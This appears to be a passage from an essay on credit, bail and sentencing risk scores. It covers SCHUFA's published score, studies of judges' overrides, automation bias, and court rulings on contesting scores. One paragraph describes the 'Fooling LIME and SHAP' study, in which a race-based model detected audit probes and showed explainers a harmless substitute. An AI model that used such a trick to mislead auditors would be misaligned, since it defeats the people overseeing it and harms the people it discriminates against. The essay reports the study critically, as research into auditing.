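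Developers who keep a complex model often add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that a simple explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because a simple explanation that was always right could replace the model. If an explanation matches the model's output in 90% of cases, a refused applicant can't know whether their case is among the other 10%.

LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's decisions, makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The largest weights in that formula become the explanation. But many of the copies are unrealistic, such as an application from a 20-year-old who has had a credit card for 15 years.

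Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Using the Broward data, they built a model that decided real cases entirely by race. They added a second program that recognised altered copies and sent them to a harmless model based on an irrelevant fact. LIME then named that fact as the main reason for the decisions. The trick worked less well against SHAP, another common method. An auditor who relied on such explanations could approve a model that discriminated by race.

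That experiment involved a dishonest developer, but a later result applies to honest ones too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) concerns methods such as SHAP, which take the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction and divide it among the inputs, so that the shares add up exactly. Suppose the average risk of default is 10%, an applicant with five credit cards has a predicted risk of 30%, and the model uses only the number of cards. The explanation must attribute all 20 extra points to the five cards. The applicant wants to know whether to close one. With four cards, the predicted risk might be 22% in one model and 34% in another. Closing a card would therefore help under the first model and hurt under the second, even though the explanation is the same for both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for reasonably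 flexible models, methods of this kind can do no better than guessing at questions like the applicant's.

A developer can answer the applicant's question correctly by changing the number of cards to four and running the model again. But that answer accounts only for the number of cards, and real actions often change several inputs at once. Closing a card, for example, might also change the age of the applicant's oldest card. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, a single credit card application could affect six factors in SCHUFA's older models, and the bureau could tell people only that the effect depended on the individual case.

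### SCHUFA publishes a score

SCHUFA holds data on nearly every adult in Germany. Banks, phone companies and online shops use its scores to decide who gets a loan, a contract or the right to pay later. It used to have more than 50 scores, including six for different industries that used over 250 criteria, according to Blasek's *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (2025). In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed SCHUFA to keep the formula secret. People who asked for their data saw a "basic score", a weighted average that played no role in decisions, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, told heise online.

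In March 2026 the credit bureau SCHUFA introduced a score from 100 to 999 that anyone can view for free. The score is the sum of points for twelve criteria, such as the age of the person's oldest credit card and how long they have lived at their address. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks."

To make this possible, the developers kept logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, but removed most interactions, in which one fact changes the effect of another. They also preferred criteria that move the risk in only one direction. For example, the risk rises with each loan taken out in the past year. Blasek notes that age and neighbourhood no longer count, though young people still lose points for short credit histories.

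Some of these changes reduced accuracy. Before the launch, SCHUFA manager Andre Muhle told heise online that newer data had significantly improved the score, but that dropping criteria that were hard to explain had undone some of the gain. He said the final version would predict defaults about as well as the old scores, which dated from 2016 and used data from 2014. This suggests that SCHUFA could have built a more accurate score from the new data if the score had not needed to be explainable. SCHUFA's public descriptions give no AUC or other accuracy figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy was lost.

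Banks can measure a score's accuracy on their own customers. banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database*, written by a consultant to banks, explains that a bank may have to show its supervisor that a new score separates good and bad borrowers in its own accounts, usually over at least five years. SCHUFA therefore keeps old records of loans, debts and insolvencies so that it can calculate what the new score would have been on past dates. It may have been obliged to delete some of these records. In July 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA was keeping them. SCHUFA does not list them separately when people request a copy of their data.

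Consumer advocates fear that companies will be tempted to use the old records in real decisions. The consultant replies that no company with current information would rely on outdated information. But a lender could use both, and an old insolvency might still help predict default. There is no public evidence that any lender has done so.

Publishing the points has not satisfied everyone whose score fell. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, describes complaints from March to May. One man with more than €300,000 in savings and no debts objected to a score of 695. Another person's score rose under the old system, then fell sharply a day later under the new one. The complaints were chosen because they were striking, so they don't show how common such cases are. Some of the confusion was hard to avoid, because nobody can trace why a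 score changed when the old formula was secret, even if the new one is public.

Some people also complained that they now felt pressure not to switch banks or phone companies, because they could lose points. The published criteria discouraged people who were not trying to deceive anyone from a sensible way to save money, a problem that arguments about gaming overlook. Blasek asks why opening three accounts or cards within 28 days should earn 82 points, while opening them within three months earns none. The published criteria give the points for each fact but not the evidence for them.

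### The scores SCHUFA did not publish

On 30 September 2026 NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that companies could still get other SCHUFA scores and data. According to the summary of their findings in Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, and lenders request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also buy information from a pool of 40 criteria. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) adds that the mortgage score uses different criteria and weights, and that more special scores are planned. It also reports that the extra data can include the number of a person's loans and the size of their loan and leasing commitments.

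SCHUFA denied breaking its promise. It said it had never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new score would replace only the six industry scores by the end of 2028. Its earlier statements partly support this. The project's slogan was "One score for all", but heise online reported at the time that the most individualised models would be exempt. It is debatable whether that exemption covers a mortgage score offered to lenders in general.

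Lenders have good reason to want more than one score. IT Finanzmagazin, which harshly criticises SCHUFA for damaging public trust, also points out that a bank should not assess a €500,000 property loan in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. That justifies a separate mortgage score, but not secret criteria. SCHUFA has already published a formula and stayed in business. Before the launch, it had also begun to show the complete algorithm to business customers who signed a confidentiality agreement, so companies that buy scores could see the method before the people being scored could.

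The industry scores that SCHUFA is replacing affect far more people than the mortgage score. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of the companies that used the industry scores have adopted the new one, including only eight of the 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use it by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval to switch, which explains some of the delay. Meanwhile, a person may study the twelve criteria, improve their published score and apply to a company that still uses an old score.

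Even a company that has switched may base its decision on something other than the score. A study summarised by the German science news service idw found that a recorded payment default influences credit decisions more than the score does, and that a bank relies less on the credit bureau when it already knows the applicant. Schaaf (2026) reports in *Schufa* that since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what affects its score most, and vzbv has asked whether the new law reliably covers every credit score.

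If a bank refuses a mortgage to an applicant with a high published score, the cause could be the separate mortgage score, the extra data, an old industry score or the bank's own model. Even if SCHUFA published all of its formulas, the applicant wouldn't know which of these led to the refusal. Only the bank can tell them which scores and data it used.

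## Do the people who receive a score correct its mistakes?

When critics point out a score's errors, the agency that uses it often replies that the score is only advice and a person decides. The Israeli army said something similar about Lavender, and judges may depart from COMPAS and the PSA. This is reassuring only if reviewers reject wrong scores, accept right ones, and don't override scores more readily for some groups than for others.

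Overriding scores can easily create more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose a score correctly predicts the outcome for 65 of 100 defendants, roughly COMPAS's record in Broward County, and a judge overrides 20 of the predictions. If the judge picks those 20 at random, about 7 of the overrides correct a mistake and 13 create one, so the number of errors rises from 35 to 41. If all errors are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them correct a mistake.

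### Judges who ignore the score

In June 2011 a Kentucky law made judges consider a risk score they had previously been free to ignore. The law also recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) describes how a court officer collects the facts and presents them to a judge within 24 hours of an arrest. The judge has a few minutes to decide, and must give a reason for departing from the recommendation.

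The release rate for these defendants rose by 4 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. It would have risen by 37 points, from 63% to 100%, if judges had always followed the recommendation. The median judge released only 37% of the defendants without money bail.

The share of all defendants released without having to post bail rose more at first, by 13 points. But Megan Stevenson, a law professor who studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The two increases can differ because some defendants would have paid their bail and gone home anyway. Albright quotes a Kentucky judge who found it hard to defer to a "mathematical model that I don't really understand all that well."

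In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people who scored below a threshold. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the threshold with those just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative.

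Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentences before and after the change with those for offences it did not cover. Virginia locked up as many nonviolent offenders as before, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges appeared to use the score less.

Age explains much of why judges depart from the score. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score. A judge who gives a high-scoring 19-year-old a short sentence may agree with the prediction but think it a bad reason for a longer sentence.

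Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that studies such as Kleinberg's comparison of software with New York judges overestimate how often judges predict badly. In the published version (2024), they estimate that if judges had strictly followed the scores, incarceration would have fallen overall but young defendants would have received longer sentences. Whether judges were wrong to override the scores depends partly on the purpose of sentencing.

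### Do overrides beat the algorithm?

Bail is a better test, because judges are legally required to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a score and often overrode it.

They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how the 80 with the lowest scores would have behaved. This separates poor predictions from a preference for jailing more or fewer people. The judge had jailed some of those 80, so the researchers used the results of lenient judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had, to project what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.

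On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The findings depend on the projection, but they held under several ways of making it. They were also similar across age groups, so leniency towards the young, which mattered in Virginia, is unlikely to explain them.

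The best judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the best judges gave more importance to mental health, addiction and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

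The two groups didn't differ in experience or political affiliation, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

### The same advice, applied unevenly

The Kentucky reform gave the same recommendation to everyone with the same score, but white defendants benefited more. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examined about 142,000 cases. Before the reform, judges released about 30% of both Black and white defendants without money bail. The recommendation raised that share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

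Black defendants had higher scores on average, so some gap would have appeared even if judges had followed every recommendation. Albright estimates that gap at 3.3 points, compared with an actual gap of 9.3 points.

The two groups benefited unequally mostly because the judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 people who qualify for release, and each treats Black and white defendants alike. The first follows the recommendation to release 80% of the time and sees 50 Black defendants. The second follows it 40% of the time and sees 300. Together they release 63% of the white defendants and 46% of the Black ones, although an audit of either judge alone would find no bias.

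Virginia's results are less clear. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate one. But disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence. In those courts, Black defendants had higher scores, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

### Two trials of the Public Safety Assessment

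The clearest way to find out how a score affects judges' decisions is to show it to them in some cases and hide it in others. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. An administrator calculated the score for every case but put it in the file only for even-numbered cases, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025).

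*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports in its final results that the score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% were released without bail when the court official saw the score, compared with 58% when the official did not. Most of that 13-percentage-point difference came from people who had to pay $500 or less.

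Police rearrested 28% of defendants in cases with the score and 27% in cases without it. That difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

A trial like this can measure the change in wrong decisions even though nobody knows how the people held on bail would have behaved if released. A decision is wrong if the court releases someone who then offends, or imposes bail on someone who would have behaved. The number wrongly given bail equals everyone who would have behaved minus those whom the court released and who did behave. The first of these numbers is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the score, so it cancels out:

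change in errors = change in (released and offended) − change in (released and behaved)

If showing the score in 1,000 cases led to 10 more releases, and 8 of those people behaved while 2 offended, the score would have prevented 8 errors and added 2, for a net reduction of 6. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 1,891 early cases from Dane County and found that showing the score left the error rate unchanged. It also calculated that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by imposing bail on people who would have behaved.

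This result does not necessarily conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, because the comparisons differ. The PSA recommended bail in about 36% of the Dane County cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, so their algorithm could not do worse merely by being stricter.

In a newer trial in four Utah counties, the judges were the strict ones. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on 9,855 cases. The table shows how often judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in the two places:

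| | Dane County (early cases) | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Score hidden | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Score shown | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| Usual disagreement | Judge more lenient | Judge harsher |

When the PSA recommended release without bail, Utah judges agreed in 20% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in 28% when they had. Seeing the score raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places, but most of the disagreement remained. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

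Griffin and colleagues tentatively attribute the lack of benefit in Dane County to the PSA, which did not separate high and low risks well there, and to bail itself, which seemed to have little effect. They estimate that bail would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants. Even a reviewer who corrected every wrong prediction could therefore change few outcomes. Imai and colleagues argue that courts need to estimate the effect of each decision, because someone whom bail would deter and someone who will offend regardless get the same high risk score.

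### When people accept a wrong score

Judges often override recommendations, but they also follow mistaken ones. Shawn Bushway and colleagues tested this in 2012 using arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines. Albright recounts that recommendations miscalculated as too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave.

Part of the attraction of a recommendation is that it shares the blame. The method for calculating Kentucky's score stayed the same in June 2011. If judges cared only about the prediction, those who already used it had no reason to change their decisions. The difficulty is that the law also made some judges look at the score for the first time. Albright (2025) therefore had to separate two effects:

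measured effect = R + (1 − ω) × L

R is the effect of the recommendation, L is the effect of learning the risk level, and ω is the share of cases in which judges already used the risk level. To estimate ω, Albright compared decisions from before the reform for people just above and just below the line between "low" and "moderate". Judges who used the labels would treat the two groups differently, and the size of the difference implied that judges used them in about 80% of cases. This estimate implies that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%.

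Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of a misdemeanour who had no risk factors. The recommendation can hardly have given judges any new information about them. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature that wrote it if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

The same motive can also lead judges to detain people. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

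Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, has also led to deaths in war. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The Patriot's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

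In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either software or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the software. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often officers accept wrong targets. But it suggests that a short introduction to a system could make users trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

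People can also rely too much on the absence of a warning. Before the Minab school strike, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not.

### What a reviewer needs

To improve on a score, a reviewer needs information that the software did not use, time to consider it, authority to overrule the score, and feedback on past mistakes. Bail hearings, strike approvals and loan refusals only partly meet these conditions.

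| | Bail hearing | Strike approval | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The defendant's side, if there is a live hearing | New images and other intelligence, if someone looks | Payslips, or the reason for a missed payment |
| Time | Often a few minutes | Seconds to hours | Usually enough, but each review costs money |
| Authority to refuse | Full, though the judge may take the blame | Formal, under pressure to keep up | Depends on the lender's rules |
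| Feedback | On the people released | Rare | On the people approved |

A judge may lack independent information even when the defendant has a right to be heard. The Utah judges made their first decision from a computer file, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal record they looked up. None of this would show that a defendant had missed court because he was in hospital. A strike reviewer who checks the same database the software used has a similar problem, because an outdated entry will still look correct.

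More time helps reviewers only if they can see the evidence behind a score. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could not have examined the evidence that a person was a fighter, and ten minutes would have helped little without access to it.

A loan officer can often get useful information by asking the applicant, who might show that a missed payment was the bank's mistake or that a new job has doubled their income. But the officer can use this only if the lender allows exceptions for applicants who score below the threshold. On a platform that decides with no human involvement, like the one Coots and colleagues studied, no loan officer can ask for this information.

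The feedback reviewers do get tends to push them towards accepting a high risk score. A bad release, a bad loan or an attack on troops comes to light more easily than a needless detention, a wrongly refused loan or the killing of a civilian wrongly chosen as a target. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

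Courts could correct some of this cheaply by regularly sending each judge figures on all the people they released, with the same figures for colleagues who handle similar cases. Judges would then see one violent arrest alongside the hundreds of defendants who came back to court. Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

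### Does oversight excuse bad tools?

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies. Most depend on people being able to spot an algorithm's mistakes, but he found that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption. Officials can then justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to a safeguard that doesn't work.

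Green wants agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works in practice. The public could then review that evidence. Under this rule, a court using a risk score would have to show that judges' overrides remove more errors than they add, not just that judges are allowed to override the score.

Some reviewers do improve decisions. A tenth of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made better decisions than the algorithm, so a ban on overrides would have prevented those judges from using their knowledge as well as preventing the others' mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool to display wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the score when it was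 wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The staff had details of the call and could look up family records themselves, so they did not depend on the score.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that skilled judges should keep their discretion to override the algorithm, while most others might do better to follow it. To apply this, a court would have to identify the skilled judges by their results, because years of experience would not show who they are. It would also have to decide whether an override made for a reason other than risk, such as a defendant's youth, should count against the judge.

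## What can a scored person find out and contest?

Sometimes only the scored person knows a fact that would correct their score, for example that a debt in their file belongs to someone with the same name. To use that fact, they have to find out that they have a score and what went into it. Then they usually have to show that the score led to the decision against them, and many claims fail at that step.

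### A defendant in Wisconsin

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing contained three COMPAS scores, all high. The judge cited them among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

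Loomis appealed, claiming a violation of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy while Northpointe kept the weights secret, that the scores described a group of similar offenders rather than him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all of these arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis had seen his COMPAS report and could check the answers, which came from public records and his own interview. It also held that the sentence was still individualized because the score was only one of several considerations. The court found that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge gave it any weight. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

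The answer on accuracy is the weakest of these because it covers the inputs but not the calculation. Glenn Rodríguez faced the same problem before New York's parole board. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the majority had turned it down.

The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that

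- the company treats the weights as a trade secret,
- the scores rest on group data and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual,
- nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population,
- some studies suggest that it may overrate the risk of minority offenders, and
- its owners need to keep re-testing it as populations change.

A judge learns from these warnings to be careful with a score of 8, but not whether this defendant's score should be a 6 or a 9. The rule about independent reasons is also hard to enforce, because a judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the offence, and the defendant then has little chance of proving that the score changed the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

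Other courts have since ordered that defendants be shown more of their assessments. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas judge used a risk questionnaire called the LSI-R to set the terms of a man's probation but showed him only a summary. The state's court of appeals held that he was entitled to see the full questions and answers, which is roughly what Loomis already had.

*State v. Pickett* (2021) went further, though it concerned forensic software and not a risk score. Prosecutors in New Jersey had used a program called TrueAllele to link a murder suspect to mixed DNA samples. An appeals court ordered them to give the defence the program's source code under a protective order, so that an expert could test it. The company had objected that the program had about 170,000 lines and that a careful reader could get through ten an hour, or eight and a half years of full-time work. A defence expert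 could find a fault without reading every line, but few public defenders could pay for even a few months of an expert's time.

A civil lawsuit came closest to reversing Loomis's position. People who had committed crimes as minors and were serving sentences of up to life sued New York's parole board, which used COMPAS. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal magistrate judge ordered Northpointe to let the plaintiffs' expert see confidential material about the tool, again under a protective order. Such disclosure is still far from guaranteed. In 2022, New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction that relied on TrueAllele, although the defence had never seen the program's code.

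### A refused phone contract in Vienna

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

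For years these rights did little for people with poor credit scores. The credit bureau said it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision, while the bank could not explain a score it had bought. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case brought by a German woman who had been unable to get a loan. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

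Slides by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) explain the reasoning. Scoring is automated, and banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with a poor SCHUFA score. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, companies could avoid the rules by dividing the work between them, and the applicant could not demand the fuller explanation from the bureau.

The next case settled what that explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the bureau told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, which did not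 fit the refusal.

CK won early and got nothing for it. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau had broken the law, and that ruling became final. But when she asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city said that the bureau had already done enough, although it had sent her nothing new. She went to court again, and the judges there appointed an expert to say what she would need. The expert's list was long:

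- the personal data behind each factor in the score,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value CK received for each factor,
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, and
- scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The last item would let her check whether the bureau had used the formula it disclosed. It would also expose other people's data, which is one reason the Viennese court asked the CJEU for guidance.

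The CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data. It said that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The judges suggested that an explanation could tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

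That suggestion happens to favour the most technically sound method, which is to re-run the model with one fact changed. A bureau might tell an applicant that three years at the same address instead of one would have been enough. But the applicant has to trust the bureau's answer, and CK had good reason not to. The expert's list would have let her check the answer, though most people couldn't have understood it.

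Under the ruling on trade secrets, a bureau that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, states that EU law rules out a national provision that denies access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Austria had such a provision. An authority with the formula could run CK's file with three years at her address and check whether the bureau had told her the truth, but it would need staff with the time and skill to do this for a dispute over €10 a month.

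### Four SCHUFA cases go back to Dresden

German courts disagreed about how to apply the 2023 judgment. The regional court in Nürnberg-Fürth held in *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025) that merely producing and passing on a score is not an automated decision, and that each case depends on how the recipient used the score. Three months later, the regional court in Bayreuth presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless someone shows otherwise. Janal (2026) complained in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* that most German civil courts had kept their old positions and were finding new arguments for them.

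Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on 21 October 2026 on how much SCHUFA must tell people about how it calculates their scores. Four people had asked the bureau for this information. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), it had already given them the scores it had sent to companies over the previous 12 months, rating grades, the estimated chance that they would pay, and the types of data used, with the default risk attached to each. They wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at these figures. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell them more, and SCHUFA appealed.

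Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, reports the federal court's reasons from its own announcement:

1. SCHUFA does not have to explain its calculation for every score it produces. The duty arises when a score is decisive for a decision with serious effects, such as a company's refusal of a contract.
2. The applicant has to prove that connection, but the bar is low. If SCHUFA sent a company the score and an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive.
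3. Where the duty exists, the letters that SCHUFA sent in 2023 were not enough.

The federal judges set aside the Dresden rulings and sent the cases back for a new hearing. The Dresden court must now decide how detailed an explanation has to be. The claimants may also rewrite their requests, which the judges found too vague.

SCHUFA won the appeal but lost the two arguments that had protected it best, and the headlines differed accordingly. Nicolas's headline described a decision in favour of the data collectors. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, stressed that the bureau can no longer refuse simply by citing trade secrets, as the same court had allowed in 2014. Rijo also stressed that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

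The presumption matters because the company that refuses an applicant holds the evidence of why it did so. Suppose SCHUFA sends a score to a phone company on Monday and the company turns the applicant down on Tuesday. The applicant can show both dates from their own letters. SCHUFA may reply that the company refused because of an unpaid bill, which is plausible, since recorded defaults seem to influence lenders more than scores do. But the proof is in the phone company's files, and SCHUFA now has the difficulty of obtaining it, which used to defeat applicants.

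The lawyer Beata Hubrig objects to the other half of the ruling. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) argues that people can now examine the calculation only after the loan has fallen through or the flat has gone to someone else. In her view, this turns a right meant to give citizens control over their data into a way of limiting the damage afterwards. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what might go wrong is not entitled to the deeper explanation.

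The GDPR's text partly supports the court, because it ties the explanation to automated decisions. But the phrase "at least in those cases" leaves room for a wider duty to explain, and Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer note that Europe's data protection authorities would extend the duty to all profiling. This matters less in practice for the score whose points SCHUFA now publishes than for the older and separate scores that it still sells.

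Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new rule on scoring, took effect on 20 November. Germany's data protection authorities concluded in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that it doesn't directly cover every credit score. It applies directly only to automated decisions, where it creates another exception to the ban on such decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Any other score still needs a legal basis under the GDPR, but the authorities want companies to consider section 37a's lists of criteria when they weigh their own interests against the applicant's. A person whose score was one factor among many therefore has no direct claim under section 37a, though it gives them some indirect protection.

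That person may do better to ask the lender. The German parliament dealt with the scoring rule in a consumer credit bill, which is the subject of the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). The EU directive behind that bill lets loan applicants ask for an explanation and a human review whenever automated processing was used in judging their creditworthiness, without having to show that the score was decisive. But the directive does not help people applying for phone contracts or flats.

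### An American refusal letter

In the United States an applicant doesn't need to ask a court whether a refusal gives them a right to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used and explain how to get a free copy of the report. A typical notice might read:

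> We cannot approve your application. The main reasons are the proportion of your card balances to your credit limits and the length of your credit history. We used a report from the credit bureau named below, which did not make the decision and cannot explain it. You have 60 days to request a free copy of the report, and you may dispute any errors in it.

The reasons come from a calculation. The official commentary on the regulation accepts several methods. One is to compare the applicant's points for each fact with the average for people who only just passed, and list the facts with the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the threshold is 600 and an applicant scores 580:

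| Fact | Applicant's points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 170 | 180 | 215 |
| Card balances | 110 | 140 | 145 |
| Length of credit history | 90 | 110 | 112 |
| Income | 210 | 170 | 178 |
| Total | 580 | 600 | 650 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on card balances (30 points) and length of history (20), which are the two reasons given in the letter. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls furthest behind on payment history (45 points) and card balances (35). A lender using that method would have sent the same person a different letter, and both letters would be lawful.

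Neither letter tells the applicant that they were only 20 points short, or that paying down the cards to an average level would have been enough. The lender doesn't even have to say in which direction a fact counted. In the commentary's example, a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggested would be more useful to this applicant, because it would tell them that they would have been approved with lower card balances.

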